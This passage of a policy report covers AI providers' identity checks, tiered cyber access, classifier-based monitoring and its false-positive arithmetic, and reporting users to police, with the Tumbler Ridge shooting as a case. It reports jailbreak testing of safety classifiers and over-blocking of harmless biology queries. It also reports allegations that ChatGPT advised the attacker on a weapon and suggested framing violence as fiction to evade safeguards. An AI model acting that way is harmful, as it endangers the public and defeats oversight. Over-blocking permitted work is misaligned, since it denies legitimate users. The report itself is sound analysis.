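Anthropic runs a similar scheme, which it reorganised in October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. Two are for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking and patching flaws |
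| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems, such as power grids |

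An individual applying for Defense Access needs a photo ID and a description of their security work. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must show that the company takes security seriously, for example with a recognised certificate or a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws and has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with professional certificates, and supplies a recent contract, test report or client reference.

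A genuine tester who passes a passport check may still lack the client's consent. These requirements make it more likely that the applicant works with permission, but Anthropic still has to take the team's word that the client agreed to any particular test.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. This gives the government some say in who can use a private company's product, although the page doesn't specify whether officials can veto an applicant.

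Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a power company's testers would get no extra help with biological viruses.

Verified users are still monitored. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the programme unless their organisation has an exemption, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the programme to banks' treatment of risky customers, who face deeper checks at the start and closer scrutiny afterwards.

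### Passports and selfies

Anthropic also checks the identity of some users who have not applied for special access. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks for a physical identity document, such as a passport or driving licence, and sometimes a live selfie. It does not accept photocopies, digital licences, student cards or temporary paper IDs.

An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic does not copy them but can view them through Persona's system when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images but does not give the period on its help page.

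Anthropic wrote identity checks into a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that the data involved include an identity document, a photo or video, and a template of the user's facial geometry, which some laws treat as biometric data.

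PPC Land also quotes a lawyer, Tanya Chib, who sees a problem under European data protection law, which treats consent as valid only if people can refuse without negative consequences. The policy does not say what happens to users who decline. If they lose their accounts, it is hard to call the check voluntary.

It is unclear how many people face the check. A spokesperson said it applies to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Under the help page's broader wording, users may also see the request when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of "routine platform integrity checks". Anthropic could therefore check many more people without changing its published terms.

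Someone who fails Anthropic's check can retake the photo, try another document, and then ask staff to review the case. OpenAI is stricter, and its *API Organization Verification* states that nobody can manually override a result and that the company will not give further details of its decision. OpenAI accepts documents only from a list of supported countries, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. Those who fail keep the access they already had.

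OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed the affected individuals' access to Daybreak Blue. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. Both companies decide appeals against their own refusals. A government that made such checks compulsory could at least give people a right to reasons for a refusal and to an outside review, which companies have little incentive to offer.

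### Models the public cannot use directly

AI companies have sometimes gone further and hand-picked the users of their strongest cyber and biology models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had models of similar ability.

In August, Anthropic found a way to offer some of the benefit of Mythos 5 without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background. A customer might submit a program and receive a list of suggested patches, but couldn't ask the model to write an attack. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a comparable arrangement, in which approved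 security firms use OpenAI's restricted models on a customer's behalf. Designs like these reduce the need to identify the final customer but don't remove it, because a dishonest customer could use a list of patches to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic's version is meant to scan only code that the customer owns.

The restrictions have loosened quickly. In April, only selected organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos class of models. Since October, the company's lowest tier has included them, so a verified individual with a paid account can now apply for access.

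Access to biology models has remained limited to institutions. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research and drug discovery, to qualified American companies in April and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires an organisation to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, to have controls against misuse, and to limit the model to approved users.

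Vetting the institution makes sense as a safeguard against a lone researcher with bad intentions, because the laboratory knows its staff better than OpenAI can. It would help much less against a weapons programme that has respectable laboratories. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, for example, presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

### A freelance security tester under three designs

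Suppose a freelance security tester has no passport, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts her country's flimsy paper identity card. Companies hire her to find security flaws in their websites. She uses an AI model to review code, confirm that a flaw is real and write up her findings.

If the law required everyone to prove their identity at sign-up, she could not open an account. She would lose help with her invoices as well as with her testing, although the invoices aren't dangerous. She might borrow the account of a cousin abroad. Any company looking for users who hide their identity would then have one more harmless person to sort through.

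If the company checked only flagged accounts, she could work normally until one of her requests looked like an attack, which in her job would happen soon. She would then have to produce a document she doesn't have, perhaps in the middle of a contract. A careful criminal who asked only ordinary-looking questions, like the Moscow procurement manager, might never have to show ID.

Under tiered access she would keep the ordinary model, which would help her review code and write reports but might refuse to test whether a flaw could be exploited. This design would harm her the least of the three, but a passport alone would give her only limited extra access. Anthropic's individual tier covers her independent research, such as looking for flaws in return for a reward, but work for clients needs separate approval. Both companies reserve penetration testing for organisations. To qualify with Anthropic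 as a small firm, she would need to register a business, find a second certified tester and wait a year, whereas she could download an open-weight model the same afternoon.

A better rule for her would accept other evidence, such as a reference from an established client or a professional body, much as Anthropic already accepts a client reference from a small firm. A reference would be weaker proof of her name than a passport, but stronger proof that people hire her to do this work, which is what the company most needs to know.

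### What governments require

China has the broadest identity-check rule. Its Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since January 2023, cover services that generate text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify users' real identities, using a phone number, a national identity number or the state's online identity service. A phone number is enough because Chinese phone companies have to check a customer's identity documents before selling a SIM card. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to sign an agreement with each registered user but do not add a second identity check.

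These rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do not identify people who use Claude through an unofficial reseller, since Anthropic does not serve China. Dissidents who write leaflets under false names are still exposed, because the police can use a phone number to find a dissident as easily as a poisoner.

The European Union does not require identity checks on people who use AI models. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. By signing it, developers of the most capable models agree to take appropriate safety measures. The code lists limiting API access to vetted users as one example, but signatories can choose other measures.

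In the United States, the California and New York laws on frontier developers do not require them to identify users. But on 12 June 2026 the federal government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order was almost impossible to follow without identifying users. Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a method of getting round Fable's safeguards, and considered the method minor.

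Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the company responded to the order by switching both models off for everyone. It did so because restricting use by nationality was difficult, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not tell American users from others, so Americans lost access too. Mythos 5 was back in use by August.

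Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Existing checks of identity documents would only partly do this. Both companies accept driving licences, which usually don't show nationality. When a bank's staff use Claude through the bank's account, only the bank knows which of them are foreign.

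An order like this could push companies to identify all their users, since a company that knew everyone's nationality could keep serving users the order didn't cover. If a government wants that result, it would be better to propose an identity rule openly, so that people could object before companies collected their passport details.

### Borrowed names and stolen papers

OpenAI says on its application page that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". People can use stolen documents, pay someone else to pass the check, or buy access from a reseller who has already passed it.

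Requiring the physical document stops a thief who has only a scan of somebody's passport. Requiring a selfie also stops a thief who has the passport itself, at least if the software can spot a faked video. If an account requires a hardware key, a stolen password isn't enough to log in. None of these measures helps when the real owner cooperates, because a person who rents out an identity can take the selfie and hand over the key.

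Stolen API keys need a different remedy. A hacktivist used them to access Claude for a month in the spring of 2026. Anthropic now requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, so the hacktivist would have had to steal new ones at least every week. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys in this tier on 15 December 2026.

AI companies restrict resale mainly through contracts. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell their access or build it into products for outsiders. Anthropic approves each outside service separately and does not yet allow any that let customers prompt the model themselves. Honest security firms will obey such terms, but the anonymous sellers of access to frontier models already ignore the terms they agreed to.

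Identity checks hinder people who need many accounts more than people who need one. Three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. If each account had required a different real person, and renting an identity cost a hypothetical $20, the companies would have paid about $480,000, while someone planning a single attack would pay $20. The companies could have afforded that, but they would also have had to recruit about 24,000 people, some of whom would have revealed the scheme.

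That makes a one-person-one-account rule reasonably promising against large-scale copying and fake social networks, and a poor defence against a patient terrorist.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

Every identity check also creates a record that someone can steal. In 2011, hackers stole such records on 35 million South Koreans. A company can limit the damage by collecting only the information it needs.

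Anthropic already uses a separate company, Yoti, to check users' ages. Yoti estimates the user's age from a selfie, checks a document, or accepts an "over 18" credential from its own app. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, Yoti deletes the images and personal data after the check, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. Yoti still handles the document briefly, so the user has to trust it to delete the data.

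The blind signature, a cryptographic method David Chaum invented in the early 1980s, can protect the user's privacy even if the checker and the AI company later compare their records. Suppose a professional body wants to certify that our freelance tester is qualified, without being able to track where she uses the certificate. The body publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by *n*.

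1. The tester picks a serial number *m* and a random number *r*, and sends the body *m* × *r*^*e*. The random number disguises the serial number.
2. The body checks her qualifications, raises what she sent to the power *d*, and returns the result. The three numbers are chosen so that this equals *m*^*d* × *r*.
3. She divides by *r*, which leaves *m*^*d*. This is the body's signature on a serial number it has never seen.
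4. She gives *m* and the signature to the AI company, which raises the signature to the power *e*. If the answer is *m*, the signature is genuine.

With *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, she might pick *m* = 4 and *r* = 2. She sends 4 × 2³ = 32. The body computes 32⁷, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 33, and she halves that to get 16. The company checks that 16³ = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4, her serial number. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the serial number first, so that nobody can forge a signature.

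The company knows that the professional body approved this customer, but not who she is. If the company bans her certificate's serial number, she cannot use that certificate again. But she could ask for another unless the professional body limits how many it gives each person. She could also sell her certificate, just as she could rent out an account verified with a passport.

A more basic drawback of an anonymous certificate is that nobody could trace the user after an attack. This may be acceptable for someone seeking a higher tier, since the company mainly wants to know whether she is qualified. But it would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to help the police find dangerous users.

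One compromise is to have a third party hold users' names. The AI company would receive only a reference code and confirmation that the user had passed the identity check, and the third party would match the code to a person only if a court ordered it. Anthropic's arrangement with Persona falls short of this, because Anthropic can open the records itself. The third party would be an attractive target for hackers, because it would hold the names of AI companies' users in one place.

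Who the third party is also matters. Since July 2025, China has had rules for a voluntary national service that gives internet users a code to present in place of their name and identity number. A chatbot company that accepts the code need not learn who the user is, but the police can find out because the state runs the service.

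## How providers monitor conversations and how often they would be wrong

Even after checking a customer's passport, a company has to examine conversations to learn what the customer asks its model. A large provider receives so many conversations that people can't read them all, so providers use software to pick out a small number and people to judge those.

### From a score to a ban

Providers mostly use classifiers to pick out conversations. These are programs that score how likely text is to belong to a category, such as help with a chemical weapon. If the score passes a threshold, the classifier flags the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company also uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.

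Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system for classifying weapons questions. A program that takes little compute, called a probe, checks every exchange by reading the numbers that Claude computes internally while it writes an answer. If the numbers look suspicious, a slower and more accurate classifier reads the question and answer together and can help to block the reply. It is acceptable for the probe to make many mistakes, because most of them only lead to a second check.

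Providers also compare requests across an account's history, using logs like those Anthropic keeps for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that espionage and extortion campaigns are visible only through such comparisons.

People usually review a conversation after it is flagged or reported. OpenAI's trained reviewers read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and look for any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or send the case for deeper investigation. Whether to call the police is a separate decision. Only a small set of approved reviewers at Anthropic can open the logs that businesses must let the company keep, and a tamper-proof record shows each time they do.

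Most flags have mild consequences. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans people only in "a very limited set of circumstances", according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. When it does ban someone, it may close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal by email, but OpenAI says only that it "may" give them its reasons, according to *Transparency & content moderation*. OpenAI describes these stages without giving the number of conversations its staff read or the share of bans it reverses, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work.

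### What a person gets to read

A user's privacy depends heavily on what other people read. Under aggregate analysis, staff see only summaries of what large groups of users do. Under flag-and-review monitoring, they read the conversations that software flags. Under open inspection, staff or officials can read any conversation they choose.

Anthropic's Clio system shows how much a company can learn from summaries of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Clio*. A model first notes each conversation's topic. Software converts each topic into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar topics, and uses the lists to form groups. A model then gives each group a title and a summary, and Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. An analyst might learn that many people want help with traffic modelling, but not who they are or what they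 wrote.

Clio protects privacy at four points:

1. The model leaves private details out of its notes on each conversation.
2. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
3. The model leaves private details out of the group's summary.
4. A model reads the finished summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. When they ran it on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final results. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense would do little to limit wider use.

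The privacy result is encouraging, but it comes from a check for accidental leaks and gives no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies the harder case, in which someone deliberately tries to extract private information from summaries like these.

Clio in this form would not find a lone person planning an attack, because it discards small groups. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to accounts. This helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. The same software can produce anonymous statistics or help identify individuals, depending on its settings, so a law that allowed only aggregate analysis would have to specify those settings.

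Providers usually use flag-and-review monitoring to catch individual misusers. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* states that the company's experts review material for such abuse only when a classifier has flagged it. Anthropic promises that by default none of its staff can read the logs it requires from businesses. Eligible businesses can get a record of each access, so they don't have to rely entirely on that promise.

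In the newer systems, business customers keep control of their logs, and nobody at the AI company needs to read anything. Many regulated businesses told Anthropic that their own staff had to review the flags, because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents. A customer who disagrees with OpenAI's response to an alert can share the text in an appeal.

This should work well when the culprit is a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen key. It works badly when the culprit is the customer, who would then be investigating itself. OpenAI could still cut off such a customer, but its staff would have to decide without seeing the conversation.

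### How accurate the classifiers are

A classifier can miss misuse, or it can flag something harmless, which is a false positive. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but increases false positives.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the most detailed published figures. It reports a test of Anthropic's two-stage system for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which ran in the background on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The first stage, a probe, sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false-positive rate should be no higher than that.

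Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% that its original system refused, but the new design explains little of that drop, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The new design's clearer advantages are that it costs much less to run and is harder to break.

Misses are harder to measure. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the new system over more than 1,700 hours and found one method that got fairly detailed answers to most of eight forbidden questions. The original system had cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of those that would otherwise have worked. These tests show how well the classifiers resist people trying to get forbidden answers, but not what share of real misusers they would catch, especially those whose questions look ordinary.

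For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose to accept many more false positives. It expected the classifiers to trigger in less than 5% of sessions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. A session can contain many queries, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05%. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and calls this extra caution a "safety margin". When a request is blocked, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model instead.

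The margin in biology was so wide that Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut the number of switches to a weaker model by about 85%. In a small, unsigned test from before the update, posted on the website seconds0, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

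Government pressure can also increase false positives. After the US government objected to a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Officials who complain only about missed misuse give providers an incentive to flag too much, just as fines lead banks to file weak reports.

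Error rates can differ widely even between models from the same company. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often Claude models refused to engage with genetic sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxin sequences and 7% of the harmless ones, while Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the harmless ones. Haiku 4.5 engaged with almost all sequences of both kinds. Refusing a request is different from flagging it as misuse, but if a rule treated every refusal as a flag, a harmless researcher's chance of being flagged would depend heavily on which model they used.

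False positives also fall more heavily on some people than others. Tamkin and colleagues compared the flags from Anthropic's 2024 classifiers with a second model's judgement of the same conversations. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for résumé help, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information. They also flagged security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The second model could be wrong too, though the game statistics seem harmless.

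### One misuser in a million

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false flags if the base rate, the share of users who are misusers, is low enough. Nobody knows the base rate for AI models, so the figures here are invented.

Suppose a billion people use a model and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, seriously misuse it. A detector catches 95% of these misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

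- Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- False flags: 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000
- Share of flags that are right: 950 ÷ 1,000,950 ≈ 0.095%

Fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct, even though the detector wrongly flags only one harmless person in a thousand. Catching every misuser would add only 50 correct flags to a million false ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would help much more, raising the share of correct flags to about 0.9%.

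*ConformalGuard* (2026) makes the same point with an email filter. A 1% false-positive rate sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts, and a 1.5% rate sends 750. A test with equal numbers of good and bad emails would not reveal that difference, so a company could miss it until the analysts fell behind.

Now suppose the company uses the same detector only on a restricted tier of 100,000 users, of whom 10, or one in 10,000, are serious misusers.

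- Correct flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False flags: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- Share of flags that are right: 9.5 ÷ 109.5 ≈ 9%

About 9 flags in 100 are right, and staff have about 110 cases to examine instead of a million. The improvement comes entirely from the higher base rate, which may be realistic if people who want dangerous capabilities apply for the tier that offers them. If the company's checks kept most of those people out, the base rate would fall and flags would be less reliable, though there would also be less misuse to find.

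The example understates how many users would be wrongly flagged, because it counts errors per user, while the published 0.05% is an error rate per query. If someone sends 1,000 harmless queries in a year, and each has an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a flag, the chance of at least one flag is 39% (1 − 0.9995^1000). At that rate, a company that treated a single flag as evidence against the user would suspect about 390 million of its billion users.

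### Second reviews and combined flags

Human review can remove most false flags. Suppose one reviewer recognises 90% of the flagged misusers and wrongly confirms 1% of the flagged harmless people, and a second reviewer is equally accurate on the cases the first confirmed.

| Stage | All users: people still under suspicion | Share who are misusers | Restricted tier: people still under suspicion | Share who are misusers |
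|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | about 1,000,950 | 0.09% | about 110 | 9% |
| After one review | about 10,900 | 8% | about 10 | 90% |
| After two reviews | about 870 | 88% | about 8 | 99.9% |

At ten minutes per case, the first review of all users would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 people working full time for a year. A large AI company could afford that. The loss of privacy is harder to accept, because the reviewers would read the conversations of a million harmless people. The two reviews together would find about 770 of the 1,000 misusers and leave about 100 harmless people under suspicion. In the restricted tier, the first review would take less than three working days.

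The calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's, but a novelist's questions about poisoning a reservoir might mislead both. A second review helps most when it adds new information, such as the account's history or proof that the user works in a laboratory.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false flags much less when the detectors make the same mistakes. If a company acted only when two equally good detectors agreed, and their errors were independent, it would get about 900 correct flags and 1,000 false ones among its billion users, so nearly half the flags would be right. But if the second detector repeated a fifth of the first one's false flags, there would be 200,000 false ones, and fewer than one flag in 200 would be right. Acting when either detector flagged a user would catch almost every misuser but would also produce about two million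 false flags.

Detectors are more useful together when they work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

A company can also wait for several flags on one account before acting. If errors were random, only about one in 6,000 users making 1,000 harmless queries a year would get five false flags. But errors aren't random, and a virologist might get five in a morning of ordinary work. Waiting is also a poor policy when a single answer could do serious harm.

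Providers should respond more mildly when their evidence is weaker. Switching someone to a less capable model for one question does little harm if the flag is wrong, so it can reasonably happen automatically. A ban needs stronger evidence. Tamkin and colleagues state that Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups alone, because those groups could include harmless users.

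These figures support a narrow duty to monitor. A government could limit the duty to restricted tiers or a few specified dangers, where flags are more likely to be right and reviewers have fewer conversations to read. Monitoring everyone would reach more misusers, including any who never apply for a restricted tier, but reviewers would spend most of their time clearing innocent people.

### What governments could ask for without names

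A government can learn much about AI use without learning who the users are. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists figures that a government could request from companies, such as the number of users, the volume of use by industry and region, and what people use the models for. These figures would mainly help officials notice broad effects, such as a critical industry relying too heavily on one company's model.

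Britain has precedents for both voluntary and compulsory collection of such figures. Payment companies give its statistics office aggregated data, and a 2017 law lets the office require businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary requests are more flexible, but Stein and colleagues warn that the companies that provide the most information may not be typical. They also expect companies to object that figures broken down by industry or region could reveal gaps in the market to competitors.

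Measuring covert misuse requires different statistics. A government could ask a company how many users it flagged, how many flags its reviewers upheld, how many people it banned and how many appeals succeeded. If companies reported these figures separately for each type of danger, officials could compare companies and see whether a rule was producing mostly false flags. The number of confirmed misusers would still not give the true base rate, because it would leave out the misusers the company missed.

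An auditor could check some of these figures. By reviewing a random sample of 1,000 flagged cases, with the names removed, the auditor could usefully estimate how many flags were right. Sampling unflagged users would do little to measure misses, because if one user in a million is a misuser, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. The auditor would have to submit test conversations instead. CAISI has already tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Such tests should also count the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, because a classifier that blocked everything would pass a test that measured only how much misuse it stopped.

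Governments could also set minimum standards for monitoring, such as a limit on false positives, human review before a ban, and a right to an explanation and an appeal. De Mello Barreto suggests further legal limits. Software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, and companies could not pass on unflagged conversations in bulk. Companies would also have to delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant required them to keep it. An independent board would check that the monitoring did not gradually expand.

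A limit on false positives would require regular measurement on real traffic. *ConformalGuard* warns that a classifier tuned on test data can have a substantially different false-positive rate in use. The method it examines controls the rate better, but only while new messages resemble those used to set the threshold. People's questions change when there is an epidemic or a new model is released.

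Anthropic has proposed a voluntary industry standard and is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating ways of getting around safeguards. Each method would be rated on how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. All four criteria concern misuse that gets through, so a government that also wanted to protect harmless users would have to add a measure of how often safeguards block them.

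## When providers report users to the police

When a provider's staff decide that a user looks dangerous, they must also decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. Police can search the user's home or make an arrest, so a mistaken report can do an innocent person much more harm than a mistaken ban.

### Four rules that people confuse

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is going to shoot his former wife on Friday. The law could treat the company that runs the chatbot in four ways.

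| Rule | What it means for the company | If nobody at the company has noticed the message |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to disclose | It may tell the police, but need not | It has done nothing wrong |
| Duty to report | It must tell the police what it knows | It has done nothing wrong |
| Duty to look | It must search conversations for such threats | It may have broken the law by not searching |
| Duty to warn | It must take reasonable steps to protect the woman, such as telling her | It has usually done nothing wrong |

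The duty to warn comes mainly from psychotherapy. In 1969 a student at the University of California killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a psychologist that he intended to. The psychologist had told the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go, but nobody warned Tarasoff. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, and that telling the police may not be enough. A chatbot company would struggle to carry out this duty, because a user may never name the victim.

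### Emergency disclosure in the United States

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally forbids email and messaging companies from revealing what their customers write. One exception lets a company give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the emergency requires disclosure without delay. The company decides whether a case qualifies, and the act does not punish it for choosing not to disclose.

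It is unclear whether the act covers chatbots, since Congress had services like email in mind. In December 2026 a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown that the relevant part, the Stored Communications Act, applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge was deciding only whether to keep some court records secret, so another court could still find that the act applies.

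Whether the act applies affects how early a company can call the police. If it applies, a company that reads a vague threat with no date may not be able to use the emergency exception and would need another exception, such as the user's consent. If it does not apply, the company has more freedom to report, but its users lack a legal protection that email users have.

### Child abuse material

American law also requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. A large provider that knowingly fails to do so faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. The same law does not require providers to monitor their users or search for the material.

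Many companies search anyway. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a drop due partly to a change that let companies combine reports about the same viral image. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, about 80 times as many as in the first half of 2024. It also had more users and offered more ways to upload images, so the rise doesn't show that abuse grew 80-fold.

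The police can act on only some of these reports. In 2022, about half of those from companies contained enough information for an investigation, such as details of the user and a possible location. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory estimated in 2024 that 5 to 8% of reports lead to an arrest, and found that officers had trouble telling which were urgent.

A duty to report threats of violence would probably work less well than a duty to report child sexual abuse images. An abuse image is itself illegal, and software can often match it to a known file. But a company would have to work out whether a paragraph about a school shooting is a threat, a short story or a bad joke.

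### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. OpenAI's software detected the account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it and banned her for breaking the rules. They also considered telling the police but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

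She then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. It then gave the details to the police.

By the time O'Leary wrote, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police, to allow for users who may be dangerous without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June account under the new criteria.

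O'Leary said the work with outside experts took place "several months ago". If OpenAI adopted the looser criteria before the attack, it could have used them to re-examine accounts it had already banned, including this one. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. OpenAI had not answered similar questions earlier.

Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon later asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Solomon understood that OpenAI had agreed to review past cases, but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

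### What the lawsuits allege

The mother of a 12-year-old injured in the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March (Patriquin, 2026, *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*). In April, the families of seven victims sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters (Sagan, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge victims' families sue OpenAI*). Witnesses to the shooting announced another 30 lawsuits in September. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

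British Columbia announced its own lawsuit in July and said on 21 September that it had filed it, also in California. The suit's central allegation is that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the police and the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI has asked the Californian court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

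Mother Jones magazine has published further claims about what ChatGPT told the attacker, based partly on unnamed sources. These claims are less well established than the facts OpenAI admits.

| Claim | Who makes it | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police | OpenAI | Admitted |
| The attacker used a second account that OpenAI missed | OpenAI | Admitted |
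| Reviewers recommended telling the police, and managers refused | British Columbia | Alleged, untested in court |
| One call to the police could have prevented the attack | British Columbia | Alleged, untested in court |
| ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and advised her on improving it | Mother Jones | Reported, untested in court |
| ChatGPT suggested getting round its safeguards by calling violent scenarios fictional | Mother Jones | Reported, untested in court |

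The conversations may settle some of this. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that they be released on 8 December, with narrow exceptions. Conversations that gave "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives or other weapons will stay secret for now.

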